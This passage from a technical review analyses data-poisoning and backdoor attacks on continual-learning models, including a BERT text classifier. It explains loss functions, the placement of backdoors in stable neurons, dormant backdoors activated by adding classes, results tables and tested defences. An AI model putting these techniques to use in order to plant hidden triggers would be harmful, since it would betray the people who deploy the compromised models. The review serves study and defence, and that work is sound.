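*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) criticises this and most other poisoning research on continual learning for assuming the attacker has too much access, either to several tasks or to the model itself. The criticism applies less to the acute attack on EWC, which needs only the last task's data.

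In their 2022 work, Umer and Polikar poisoned only the last of five tasks, again at a rate of 1%. Generative replay weights the loss on new data by $1/T$ and the loss on replayed data by $1-1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks so far. In the fifth task, the new data therefore count for a fifth of the total and the tagged images for about 0.2%, which was enough for the attack to work. The table shows Task 1 accuracy, in per cent, for a clean model and for a poisoned model with triggers in the test images. In rotated MNIST, each task turns the digits by a different angle. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers taken from the street.

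| Data | Setting | Method | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | EWC | 88 | 10 |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | SI | 88 | 14 |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | Generative replay | 95 | 11 |
| Split MNIST | Domain-incremental | Generative replay | 96 | 46 |
| Split SVHN | Domain-incremental | Generative replay | 63 | 14 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Domain-incremental | Generative replay | 81 | 40 |
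| Rotated MNIST | Class-incremental | Generative replay | 73 | 8 |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | Generative replay | 84 | 43 |

The researchers did not add the trigger to test images from the attacker's target class. An accuracy of about 10% with ten classes, or a little below 50% on split MNIST, therefore means that the trigger worked nearly every time. For generative replay, they also measured ASR directly on SVHN (98%) and CIFAR-10 (99%). Ordinary errors must account for part of the SVHN figure, because even the clean model misclassified 37% of Task 1.

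On rotated MNIST, poisoning one task in the 2022 experiments did almost as much damage as poisoning four in the 2021 experiments. All these figures measure implantation, which is how well an attacker can plant a backdoor and use it immediately. They show that a backdoor planted through one task can work on inputs from another, but they don't measure how long it lasts.

### Poison in the first task and in the last

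Measuring whether a backdoor survives requires poisoning an early task and then training the model on several clean ones. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared poisoning the first task with poisoning the last. They trained models on ten permuted MNIST tasks and poisoned 5% of either the first or the tenth. Each poisoned image had a checkerboard trigger in its upper left corner and the label of the task's first class.

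The study covered 11 methods. Four use regularization: EWC, online EWC, SI and learning without forgetting (LwF). Six use replay, with either stored or generated images. The last, context-dependent gating (XdG), gives each task its own random subset of neurons. The researchers did not use every method in every setting. For example, they left regularization out of the class-incremental tests because it performs badly there even without an attack.

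Zhong and colleagues report accuracy on triggered images instead of attack success rate (ASR), so low accuracy means the attack succeeded. Accuracy does not show which wrong answer the model gave. In the domain- and class-incremental settings, accuracy on triggered images from the poisoned task fell to nearly zero for every method.

The effect on other tasks depended on which task was poisoned. With generative replay, poisoning the first task reduced accuracy on triggered images from all nine later tasks to nearly zero. Poisoning the last task reduced accuracy on such images from the earlier tasks by only about 30%. The first result shows that the backdoor survived training on nine clean tasks, while the second shows how much a newly implanted backdoor affects earlier tasks.

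Zhong and colleagues explain the difference as a competition between the trigger and the normal features of an image. When the poison comes last, the model has already learned to recognise images from the earlier tasks by their normal features, and the method used to reduce forgetting preserves that knowledge, so the trigger has to override it. When the poison comes first, the model learns early to rely on the trigger, and the same method preserves that reliance while the model learns the later tasks.

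With generative replay, there is a more direct reason, which is that the generator also learns from the poisoned data. In a test on split MNIST, the researchers poisoned only the first task, which covered the digits 0 and 1, and later found the checkerboard in synthetic images of 2s and 3s as well. Later rounds of training therefore included triggered images even though all the new data were clean. The near-zero accuracy thus does not show that the backdoor would survive fully clean updates. Generators do not copy every pattern, however, and Pawlak and colleagues describe a 2023 attack by Kang and others that depends on a pattern the generator fails to reproduce.

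EWC is a cleaner test of whether a backdoor survives because it replays no data from earlier tasks. Zhong and colleagues repeated the domain-incremental experiment with less and less poison, down to 0.1% of one task, or 60 images out of 60,000. When they poisoned the first task at this level and then trained on nine clean ones, the EWC model averaged 14.5% accuracy on triggered images from all ten tasks, about 80 points below its accuracy without an attack. For most methods, the attack worked well at poison ratios above 1%, and accuracy still dropped noticeably at 0.1%.

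The backdoor affected other tasks in four of the five methods presented for the task-incremental setting, where spread between tasks should be hardest because each task has its own output head. The heads still share the layers beneath them, and a trigger that changes the output of those layers can mislead any head. The exception was XdG, whose tasks share few neurons.

Damage can also spread without a trigger. Pawlak and colleagues corrupted the images of one CIFAR-10 task, for instance by blurring them, but kept the correct labels. The corruption did not affect the other classes when a model learned all the classes together, but it lowered accuracy on both earlier and later classes when the model learned them in sequence with EWC or LwF. They also point out that a supplier who could corrupt only a small part of a large training set might be able to corrupt all of a small task.

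### Several chances to poison

A long sequence gives an attacker more opportunities. If each of $n$ tasks has an independent chance $p$ of containing poison, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. For ten tasks with $p = 0.3$, this is about 97%. Zhong and colleagues simulated such an attack by poisoning 1% of Tasks 2, 5 and 8 in the domain-incremental setting. It did at least as much damage as poisoning 5% of a single task. The attack also worked when each poisoned task contained only two rows of the checkerboard and the full pattern appeared only at test time. Two clean tasks followed the last poisoned one, so the experiment does test whether the backdoor survives clean training, but over far fewer tasks than the experiment with nine clean tasks.

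Part of the motivation for this research was a setting in which hospitals and other institutions take turns training a shared model, each on its own data. If the model goes through several rounds, the institutions that trained it before the attacker will also train it afterward, so the weak backward spread would not protect any of them for long.

### Conflicting evidence on survival

In other experiments, ordinary backdoors planted in an early task faded. Guo and colleagues planted three in the first task of split CIFAR-10, including BadNets, the kind of attack Zhong and colleagues used. The owner trained the model with LwF. All three attacks failed after two or three new tasks, and attention maps showed the model's focus shifting from the trigger to the animal's face.

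Zhong and colleagues had also seen the backdoor spread less on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in class-incremental tests with replay. They suspect that the models forgot the backdoor because they forgot so much else, and they expect it to persist under better learning methods. This is hard to check with their measure, accuracy on triggered images, because a model that has forgotten a task scores low whether or not the trigger still works.

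*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the longest sequences, with 20 to 35 tasks, and poisoned only the first task. The models were continual learners for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other. Eight ordinary graph backdoors started with an ASR of about 100%. By the end of the sequence, ASR had fallen to 3–7% in the class-incremental setting and 47–69% in the task-incremental setting. The latter range is not far from guessing, because each task had two classes. The paper's own attack lasted much longer, but it gives the attacker control of the whole first stage of training.

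However, these backdoors faded in models that also performed poorly on clean data. On one citation network in the class-incremental setting, a replay method had an average clean accuracy of 78% without an attack and only 14% to 19% after the ordinary attacks. The low ASR there is weak evidence of how a backdoor would behave in a model that otherwise works well.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) also reports that existing attacks weaken substantially over a sequence of tasks, and calls persistence in the class-incremental setting an open question. The strong backdoor persistence that Zhong and colleagues measured is therefore best established for permuted MNIST, where the learning methods work very well, and does not reliably extend to photographs or graphs.

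### Finding the poisoned images

Zhong and colleagues also tested a defence called activation clustering, which the owner applies after each task. Clean and tagged images with the same label tend to produce different activity inside the network. The owner sorts the training images by predicted class, records the activity in one of the last layers, and uses it to split each class into two clusters. A class that divides sharply, with one cluster about as large as the expected amount of poison, probably contains tagged images. The owner then corrects their labels and fine-tunes the model on them.

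In a test with generative replay and 3,000 tagged images in the tenth task, the suspicious cluster contained 3,021 images, including 2,896 of the tagged ones, or 96.5% of the poison. The defence missed 104 tagged images, still more than the 60 that had compromised EWC, so deleting the suspicious cluster might not be enough. Fine-tuning on the corrected images should help more, because it teaches the model to ignore the trigger. This detection rate is reported only for a 5% poison ratio, and smaller amounts would probably be harder to separate.

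Umer's dissertation, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2023), develops a defence against the invisible triggers used in the earlier Rowan experiments. A journal article with the same title describes the defence as using the faintness of the attacker's pattern against the attack. Umer tested the defence with stored and generative replay on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that it made the models considerably more robust, although the defender did not know the target task, the target class or the shape of the pattern.

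## A backdoor that stays inactive until new classes are added

In the experiments described so far, the attacker plants a working backdoor, and later training either preserves or weakens it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, designed a backdoor that later training activates. The attacker trains an image classifier in which the trigger changes few predictions, then uploads the model to a public repository. A user downloads it and trains it to recognize more classes, using clean images. The model then classifies nearly every image containing the trigger as one of the new classes. The attacker does not need to know which classes the user will add.

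### Lowering every score by the same amount

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose a model with three classes gives a photograph the scores 9, 4 and 2. In the backdoored version, the trigger lowers all three by 10, to −1, −6 and −8, so the model still picks the first class.

The probabilities stay the same too. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, ignores a common shift. If $o_k$ is the score of class $k$ and every score drops by $d$, then

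$$\frac{e^{o_k-d}}{\sum_j e^{o_j-d}} = \frac{e^{-d}\,e^{o_k}}{e^{-d}\sum_j e^{o_j}} = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

In the example, the first class has a probability of 99.2% with or without the trigger.

Now the user adds a fourth class. Its part of the output layer is new and learns only from clean images, so the trigger does not lower its score. Suppose it scores about 0 on this photograph. The first class scores 9 without the trigger, so the model predicts that class. The trigger lowers that score to −1, and the model then predicts the new class with a probability of 73%. In general, the label changes if $d$ is larger than the gap between the highest old score and the highest new one, which is 9 here.

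### Why distillation misses the shift

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on end-to-end incremental learning (EEIL), a class-incremental method that Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues (2018) introduced in *End-to-End Incremental Learning*. EEIL combines replay with distillation. When new classes arrive, the user gives the network an extra output layer for them and trains all the weights on the new images and a small store of typical old ones. The loss is

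$$L = L_C + \sum_{f=1}^{F} L_{D_f}$$

$L_C$ is the usual classification loss over all classes, old and new. Each $L_{D_f}$ is a distillation loss, as in LwF, for the classes of one of the $F$ old output layers. Because the new classes have far more images than the old ones, the user finishes with a short round of training on the same number of images from each class.

The distillation loss compares softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every old score. The loss is therefore the same for the scores 9, 4 and 2 as for −1, −6 and −8. This also holds for EEIL, which divides the scores by a constant before applying softmax, because the shift is still the same for every score after the division. The gradient for each old score is proportional to the difference between its new and previous probability. These differences add up to zero, so distillation never pushes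 all the old scores up or down together, and it can neither preserve nor repair a common shift.

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, found this weakness in models without a backdoor. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes and tested it on 8,000 images from the 80 older classes. Distillation reduced the number of images the network confused with another old class from 1,333 to 1,012, but the number it mistook for a new class rose from 4,027 to 4,314.

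The classification loss $L_C$ compares old classes with new ones, so it would raise the old scores again if some training images carried the trigger and the correct label. Clean data contain no such images. The backdoor therefore seems to survive because clean training barely affects it, rather than because EEIL protects it. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that training leaves the altered weights almost unchanged because those weights do not affect which old class scores highest.

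### Two ways to build the shift

The basic technique fine-tunes a normal classifier $f$ into a backdoored one, $f'$. For each clean image $x$, the attacker makes a copy $x'$ with the trigger and a copy $x^*$ with a random patch, and minimises

$$L_e = \text{MSE}(f'(x'),\, f(x)-d) + \text{MSE}(f'(x^*),\, f(x)) + \text{MSE}(f'(x),\, f(x))$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of scores. The first term trains the model to lower every score by $d$ when the trigger is present, and the other two train it to keep the scores unchanged when the trigger is absent. The attacker adds an ordinary classification loss on all three versions of the image so the model still labels them correctly. The trigger is a small square. The attacker optimises its pixels beforehand until the original model gives all classes similar probabilities, which makes the equal drop easier to learn.

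The neuron-level technique concentrates the backdoor in one neuron of the layer just before the output. The attacker trains the network so that this neuron responds strongly to the trigger and normally to everything else. The attacker then sets the neuron's connections to all the old classes to the same negative weight. If the neuron's response is 5 and the weight is −2, the score of every old class falls by 10. A class the user adds later gets a new connection to the neuron, without the negative weight.

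### How well the attack works

Jiang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign). They held back one, two and five classes respectively for the user to add. In one test, the user had 2,000 stored images and applied EEIL. In the other, the user fine-tuned the whole network on all the old training data and the new images, which takes as much computation as training from scratch. The table shows the results for the extended models, in per cent.

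| Data (old + new classes) | Attack | Clean accuracy, EEIL | ASR, EEIL | Clean accuracy, all old data | ASR, all old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (9 + 1) | None | 86.1 | – | 90.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (9 + 1) | Basic | 85.9 | 99.2 | 89.3 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (9 + 1) | Neuron-level | 86.9 | 100 | 90.1 | >99.9 |
| SVHN (8 + 2) | None | 91.6 | – | 94.3 | – |
| SVHN (8 + 2) | Basic | 91.4 | 100 | 93.8 | 77.6 |
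| SVHN (8 + 2) | Neuron-level | 91.2 | 100 | 94.2 | 95.8 |
| GTSRB (38 + 5) | None | 94.2 | – | 95.1 | – |
| GTSRB (38 + 5) | Basic | 93.4 | 100 | 95.5 | >99.9 |
| GTSRB (38 + 5) | Neuron-level | 93.7 | 100 | 94.9 | 100 |

Neither technique lowers clean accuracy by more than one percentage point. The test with all the old data is more informative about persistence, because the user needs no protection against forgetting and applies none. The neuron-level backdoor still works on at least 95% of triggered images. The basic backdoor weakens on two of the three collections, so extensive clean training erodes it somewhat.

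Jiang and colleagues define ASR as the share of triggered images that the model gives any wrong label, but they must have counted more narrowly. After the basic attack and EEIL on CIFAR-10, the model mislabels 14% of clean images, yet the ASR for a random patch is only 6%. They may have left out images the model already got wrong. Either way, ordinary errors cannot explain an ASR near 100%.

The backdoor has some effect even before the user adds classes. On traffic signs, a clean 38-class model labels 92% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82% for a model with the neuron-level version of the backdoor and 73% for one with the basic version. The drop in scores is evidently not quite equal across classes. The gap is much smaller on the other two datasets, and a user who does not know the trigger could not run this test.

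The training schedule may have favoured the attacker. Jiang and colleagues report a learning rate of 0.001 for all their models, while Castro and colleagues started each update at 0.1. High learning rates quickly removed ordinary backdoors in Li, Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments on drifting data. Jiang and colleagues also add at most five classes, so their experiments do not show whether the backdoor lasts through a long series of extensions.

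### Tests of existing defences

The researchers tried three well-known defences on models extended with EEIL, and ran two of them on the released model as well.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any image to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. It flagged neither the released models nor the extended ones. The search has nothing to find in a released model because the attacker's target class does not exist yet.

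STRIP overlays a suspect image with random clean images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant. It could not separate triggered from clean images in the released models, and in most cases it also failed in the extended models.

Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, removed the basic backdoor from the extended models with little loss of accuracy. The neuron-level backdoor kept a very high attack success rate even after pruning had made the model inaccurate.

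All three defences date from 2018 or 2019, and none checks the overall level of the scores. An owner who recorded the normal range of the old classes' scores might notice an input on which they all fall together, but Jiang and colleagues did not test such a check. They suggest, as future work, resetting the output layer before adding classes. This would erase the negative weights of the neuron-level attack, but the user would then have to relearn the old classes, often from very few images.

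*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) proposes a defence against backdoors that stay dormant until the user compresses the model. The defence uses a few clean samples to widen the gap in scores between the backdoor's class and the others. It would be hard to apply to a downloaded classifier if the backdoor's class has not been added yet.

### Would bias correction cancel the shift?

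Class-incremental models are biased towards their newest classes, and researchers have developed several corrections for this. The attack produces an extreme form of the same bias, so a correction might undo it. Jiang and colleagues expect their attack to work on other class-incremental methods, but they tested only EEIL. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) classifies EEIL as a bias-correction method because of its balanced final round, so the attack has worked despite one such correction, but the evidence for the others is indirect.

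Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, replace each new-class score $o$ with $\alpha o + \beta$ and leave the old-class scores unchanged. They fit the two constants on held-out images from old and new classes. In the worked example, the new class scores 0 on the triggered photograph, so any $\beta$ below −1 would return the photograph to its proper class. But an attacker could make the trigger lower the proper class's score by 25, to −16. $\beta$ would then have to be below −16, and with $\alpha$ at 1, a genuine new-class image that scores 9 for its own class and 3 for the best old one would be mislabeled. Fitting on clean images would not produce such a value. A fixed correction can therefore cancel a small drop but not a large one that appears only with the trigger.

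Zhao and colleagues instead multiply the new scores by the average length of the old classes' weight vectors divided by that of the new ones. A positive multiplier leaves a score of 0 at 0, which is still higher than −1. The neuron-level attack could even make this correction help the attacker. Suppose the old vectors have length 3 and the new ones length 4, so the multiplier is 0.75. If the attacker gives each old class a weight of −4 on a neuron that class did not use before, the old length becomes $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ and the multiplier rises to 1.25.

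However, Zhao and colleagues also clip the output layer's weights after every training step so that none is negative. This would remove the negative weights that the neuron-level attack depends on, and it should hinder the basic attack too. The features that enter the output layer are normally non-negative, so with non-negative weights and no constant term, no score can fall below zero, and the −1 in the example could not occur. Clipping is probably the most promising of the corrections against the attack, though this is inferred from the arithmetic, not shown by experiment.

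Other methods normalise the scores. A cosine classifier uses only the angle between an image's features and a class's weights, not their lengths. This limits how far a score can fall, but a trigger can still change which class scores highest. For example, suppose an old class has a weight of 1 on its own feature and −1 on the attacker's neuron, and a new class uses neither. If an image gives the old feature a value of 1 and the neuron a value of 0, the old class scores 0.71 and the new class 0. If the trigger raises the neuron's value to 3, the old class's score falls to −0.45, below the new class's.

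Research on clean models also suggests that normalisation is not enough. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024), a cosine classifier only slightly reduced the bias towards classes present in the latest training data. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for one case. If a model sees old classes only as synthetic images and new ones as real photographs, it can learn to treat signs of a real photograph as evidence for the new classes. It may then assign a real photograph of an old class to a new one despite the normalisation.

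A method called iCaRL stores examples of each class and assigns an image to the class whose average features are nearest to the image's own, without using the output scores. The neuron-level attack acts through the output weights, so it should fail against iCaRL unless the trigger also moves an image's features towards a new class.

### Choosing the target class

With this attack, the attacker cannot choose which new class the trigger produces. If the user adds only one class, only that one is possible. If the user adds several, Jiang and colleagues observed that triggered images go to the class with the largest weight from the attacker's neuron, which is set by the user's training. An attacker could make a traffic-sign classifier fail on demand but could not make it report a particular sign. The researchers suggest planting several triggers in the hope that one leads to a useful class.

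Later attacks give the attacker more control by optimising the backdoor against a simulation of the user's training. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attack was prepared on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and the user then fine-tuned the model on one of five other collections. The ASR for a chosen class was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards. On one of these collections, the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell from 91% to 4%. The dormant attack relies on a concept such as "dog" having similar features in different collections, so the attacker presumably still has to pick a class that the user will include.

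These users adapted the model to a new collection rather than adding classes to an existing set. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* presents a targeted attack for the class-incremental setting, but its backdoor is meant to work from the start.

Other kinds of later training can also activate a backdoor. *BadBone* (2026) describes an image-model backdoor that works only after the user trains a visual prompt, a learned addition to the input that adapts the model to a task. *Watch your steps* extends the idea to language models that behave normally until users fine-tune them on harmless data.

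## Backdoors placed in the neurons that change least

Ordinary backdoors planted in an early task often fade because training on later tasks changes the weights they depend on. Guo and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) measured which parts of a network change least during continual learning and designed two attacks that use those parts. The Latent Task Backdoor requires control of one task's training, while the Blind Task Backdoor requires tampered code that runs during every task.

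### Where a network changes

The researchers first trained a small network with three hidden layers on the five tasks of split MNIST. They compared six continual-learning methods, four of which they class as regularization methods (EWC, SI, LwF and context-dependent gating, or XdG) and two of which use replay (A-GEM and generative replay). For each method, they combined the weight changes between consecutive tasks into a single number, which was 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM. It averaged 5.46 across the regularization methods and 9.21 across the replay methods.

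This difference is expected, since EWC and SI penalise changes to the weights and replay does not. The numbers are useful mainly for ranking the methods, because the formula as written sums the changes within a layer before taking the magnitude, so changes in opposite directions can partly cancel.

Earlier layers changed more than later ones under five of the six methods. The first layer changed most under LwF, and the second under A-GEM. Only EWC fitted the expected pattern, with the most change in the third layer. Early layers of an image classifier would be expected to change less than the last layers because they usually detect edges and textures, which many tasks share. Changes in the early layers complicate an attack, because a neuron in a late layer can keep all its own weights and still respond differently once the layers beneath it have changed.

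Individual neurons also differed in how much they changed. In the third layer under LwF, the researchers compared 49 of the 400 neurons, chosen to cover the full range from small to large changes. A few hardly changed between the first task and any later one, while some others changed a lot in the later tasks.

An attacker who controls only one task cannot observe which neurons change least during later tasks. Guo and colleagues therefore tested whether a neuron's importance to the first task predicts its stability. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on split CIFAR-10 with the continual-learning method A-GEM. After the first task, they picked 200 neurons with high Fisher importance and 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random neurons by 0.36, and the gap widened with each task.

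The paper's appendix gives averages of 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same experiment, without explaining the difference. The important neurons moved less in both versions, but by a factor of seven in one and three in the other.

The important neurons stayed comparatively stable in this test even though it used A-GEM, which has no penalty for changing them. The same result would be less informative under EWC, which penalises changes most heavily where Fisher importance is high and so would keep those neurons stable by design.

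The researchers attribute this to different tasks relying on different neurons. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of important neurons the two tasks shared by the number important to at least one of them. The highest score was 6.4%, which for two sets of 200 neurons would mean about 24 in common. But a low score partly reflects how few neurons counted as important, since two random sets that each contained a tenth of a network's neurons would score about 5%. The direct measurements of movement are better evidence that later tasks don't change these neurons much.

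### The Latent Task Backdoor

Suppose the attacker controls one task, normally the first, in which the model learns to tell cats from dogs. The attacker wants the model to classify dogs as cats when the image contains a black patch.

The attacker calculates the Fisher importance of the network's neurons on clean pictures of cats and dogs. The paper's algorithm uses the second derivative of the loss, which is closely related to the squared derivative in EWC. The attacker then selects neurons from the most important ones, predicting that these will stay stable. Neurotoxin, the attack on federated learning, makes the opposite choice and avoids the weights that benign training changes most.

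Next, the attacker adds a small fixed value to the weights of the selected neurons and trains the network on pictures with the patch. The added value alone would affect every picture, patched or not, so this training has to make the wrong answer depend on the patch. The loss has two parts:

$$\ell_{latent} = L(\theta(x^+), y^+) + \text{ReLU}\big(L(\theta(x), y) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $x^+$ is a picture with the patch, $y^+$ is the attacker's label, and $x$ and $y$ are a clean picture and its true label. The first part trains the network to label patched dogs as cats. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the second part matters only when the loss on clean pictures exceeds the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the clean loss is 0.15, the second part is zero and training concentrates on the backdoor. If the clean loss rises to 0.5, the second part becomes 0.3,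 and training also has to restore the network's performance on clean pictures.

The attack needs this safeguard because tampering does the most damage in the neurons that matter most to a task. The researchers tie $\varepsilon$ to the size of the backdoor loss, so the tolerance for errors on clean pictures shrinks as the network learns the backdoor.

After the first task, the owner trains on clean data. If the later tasks rely mostly on other neurons, the weights that implement the backdoor should change little. EWC, if the owner uses it, may protect these weights further, because the attacker chose them by Fisher importance, which also sets the strength of EWC's penalty.

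### The Blind Task Backdoor

In the second attack, the victim unknowingly trains with the attacker's altered code for calculating the loss. Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov had described this kind of code poisoning in 2021 for models that train once. During training, the altered code puts the trigger on some of the victim's own samples, changes their labels, and calculates

$$\ell_{blind} = L(\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, L(\theta(x^+), y^+)$$

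The coefficient $\lambda$ gives the triggered samples extra weight, because there are far fewer of them than clean ones.

In continual learning, each new task could undo both the backdoor and the skills learned earlier. The altered code therefore adds a constraint for every earlier task $j$:

$$\tilde{\ell}_j \le \ell_j + \tau$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the combined clean and backdoor loss on task $j$ before the new training, $\tilde{\ell}_j$ is the same loss afterwards, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. If the loss on the cat-and-dog task was 0.30 and $\tau$ is 0.05, the new training must not raise it above 0.35.

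To enforce the constraints, the researchers use the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns each constraint into a penalty. Let $\delta_j = \tilde{\ell}_j - \ell_j - \tau$ be the amount by which task $j$ exceeds its limit. For task $i$, the code then minimises

$$\ell_i + \sum_j \lambda_j \delta_j + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_j \delta_j^2$$

In the standard method, the multiplier $\lambda_j$ grows for as long as task $j$ stays over its limit, so a lasting violation becomes more and more expensive. (The paper prints the two losses in $\delta_j$ in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.)

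Calculating $\tilde{\ell}_j$ requires samples from task $j$, but an owner who uses EWC or LwF normally keeps none. Guo and colleagues do not explain where the code gets them. If it stores old samples without the owner's knowledge, the attack adds a form of replay, which could help preserve performance on ordinary tasks as well as the backdoor.

The Blind Task Backdoor's altered code runs in every task, so of the two attacks only the Latent Task Backdoor tests persistence. Li and colleagues left the Blind Task Backdoor out of their *BadGCL* comparison because the attacker in their study could tamper only with the first task.

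### Results on images

Guo and colleagues tested both attacks with all six methods on split MNIST, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-10. They used ResNet18 and a smaller network with five convolutional layers, for a total of 36 combinations per attack. The trigger was a black patch added to 5% of the first task's images. The first task was followed by four clean tasks on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10, and by nine on permuted MNIST.

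The table shows the results of the Latent Task Backdoor on ResNet18, in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the clean accuracy of an unattacked model.

| Method | Split MNIST, ASR | Split MNIST, clean accuracy | Permuted MNIST, ASR | Permuted MNIST, clean accuracy | Split CIFAR-10, ASR | Split CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 93 | 96 (99) | 93 | 86 (87) | 90 | 80 (81) |
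| EWC | 91 | 92 (100) | 89 | 88 (92) | 90 | 82 (86) |
| XdG | 93 | 91 (94) | 92 | 79 (84) | 82 | 78 (86) |
| LwF | 91 | 98 (100) | 93 | 91 (93) | 90 | 83 (88) |
| Generative replay | 89 | 91 (100) | 91 | 35 (37) | 89 | 63 (64) |
| A-GEM | 90 | 93 (100) | 85 | 85 (89) | 93 | 88 (91) |

On the smaller network, the ASR ranged from 84% to 95%. Across both networks, it was at least 90% in 26 of the 36 combinations and lowest, at 82%, for XdG on split CIFAR-10.

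The Blind Task Backdoor had an ASR between 85% and 99%, with an average of about 94% over all 36 combinations, compared with 90% for the latent version. Because the blind attack replants the backdoor in every task, its ASR roughly indicates how well the patch can work in these networks. The latent attack stopped after one task and still came within about four points of that average, which is good evidence that it works.

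Clean accuracy falls more than the researchers suggest. They describe the losses as minimal, and outside split MNIST most were five points or less. But on split MNIST, where an unattacked EWC model is almost perfect, the latent attack reduced accuracy to 92% on ResNet18 and 91% on the smaller network. An owner who knows how easy these digits are to classify would probably notice the drop. The paper also reports that accuracy on the smaller network rose by 0.6 points under the replay methods, but the individual results in its tables average to a fall of about four points.

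The task at which the attack began made little difference. With EWC and A-GEM on both digit datasets, the researchers launched separate attacks from different points in the sequence, and the ASR stayed between 81% and 99%. It fell by an average of less than two points per task in every case, but small losses can add up. On permuted MNIST with EWC, the ASR fell by just under 1.4 points per task, which would come to about 12 points over nine later tasks.

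### Important neurons against random ones

A high ASR does not show that the choice of neurons caused it. The latent attacker controls a whole task's training, which might be enough to produce a durable backdoor anywhere in the network.

Guo and colleagues tested this by planting the same backdoor in either the important neurons or randomly chosen ones. They used ResNet18 on split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in the important neurons. When it was in the random neurons, the loss rose sharply from the second task onwards, and the backdoor failed.

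This comparison is the paper's best evidence for its central idea, because the attacker had the same access in both cases. But it covers only one method, one network and one image dataset. It also leaves out a third case, in which the attacker trains on triggered images without restricting the backdoor to particular neurons.

The comparison with older attacks is less informative. On split CIFAR-10 with LwF, the Blind Task Backdoor averaged an ASR of 92% and the latent version averaged 90%. Among the older attacks, the average was 75% for BadNets, 74% for an attack whose trigger varies between images, and 73% for a clean-label attack, which adds faint patterns to training images but leaves their labels correct. The older attacks also weakened over the sequence, as they did with generative replay. But part of the gap must come from the new attacks' control over how the model trains, since ordinary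 BadNets requires only some poisoned data.

### Other triggers

The latent attack also worked with less regular triggers. In one test, a small patch of random colours appeared at a random place in each picture. Compared with the fixed patch, the ASR was five points lower under LwF and two points lower under generative replay.

In another experiment, the trigger was a real orange ball. The researchers photographed 200 scenes that contained the ball and a main object from a CIFAR-10 class. The attack success rate was 86% under LwF and 82% under generative replay, and clean accuracy fell by about one point. The ball's size and position varied between photographs, which made the backdoor harder to trigger.

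The attacker poisoned the first task so that the model would classify birds, cars and dogs with the ball as cats. Each task in split CIFAR-10 has only two classes, so at least two of these four must have come from outside that task. It is unclear how the researchers adapted the task, and therefore how closely the result can be compared with the others.

The text experiment used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts on 20 topics, divided into ten tasks of two topics each. The model was BERT, a language model from 2018, with two extra layers on top, and the continual-learning method was XdG. The attacker added the name of Ray Lankford, a baseball player, to the end of 10% of the hockey posts in the first task and labelled them as baseball. The ASR averaged 93.4% over the ten tasks, with a low of 85% at the last. Clean accuracy was 85.2%.

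ASR cannot exceed 100%, so a final value of 85% means a persistence ratio of at least 0.85 after nine clean tasks. This is a strong result, but the choice of trigger may have contributed to it. A baseball player's name is evidence that a post is about baseball, so even a clean model might misclassify some hockey posts as baseball when the name appears. The researchers do not report how often that happens. A trigger unrelated to either sport would have made a better test.

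### What an average ASR leaves out

The comparison with the older attacks uses ASR averaged over the tasks, but an owner who deploys the model after the last task cares about the final ASR. A backdoor with ASRs of 100%, 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% over five tasks would average 75%, the same as BadNets, although it would fail on most triggered inputs by the end. Another that fell steadily from 100% to 80% would average 90%, the same as the latent attack. Averages therefore understate how badly the older attacks fade, and they can hide a gradual decline in the new ones. The text experiment shows such a decline, with a final ASR more than eight points below the average.

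The paper's descriptions also leave unclear which triggered inputs it counts. They may be pictures from the first task, tested again after each later task, which would measure whether the backdoor survives, or pictures from each new task with the trigger added, which would measure whether it spreads. The XdG results are easier to understand under the first reading, because Zhong and co-authors had found that XdG largely stops a backdoor from spreading between tasks in the task-incremental setting.

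### Generative replay and models that no longer work

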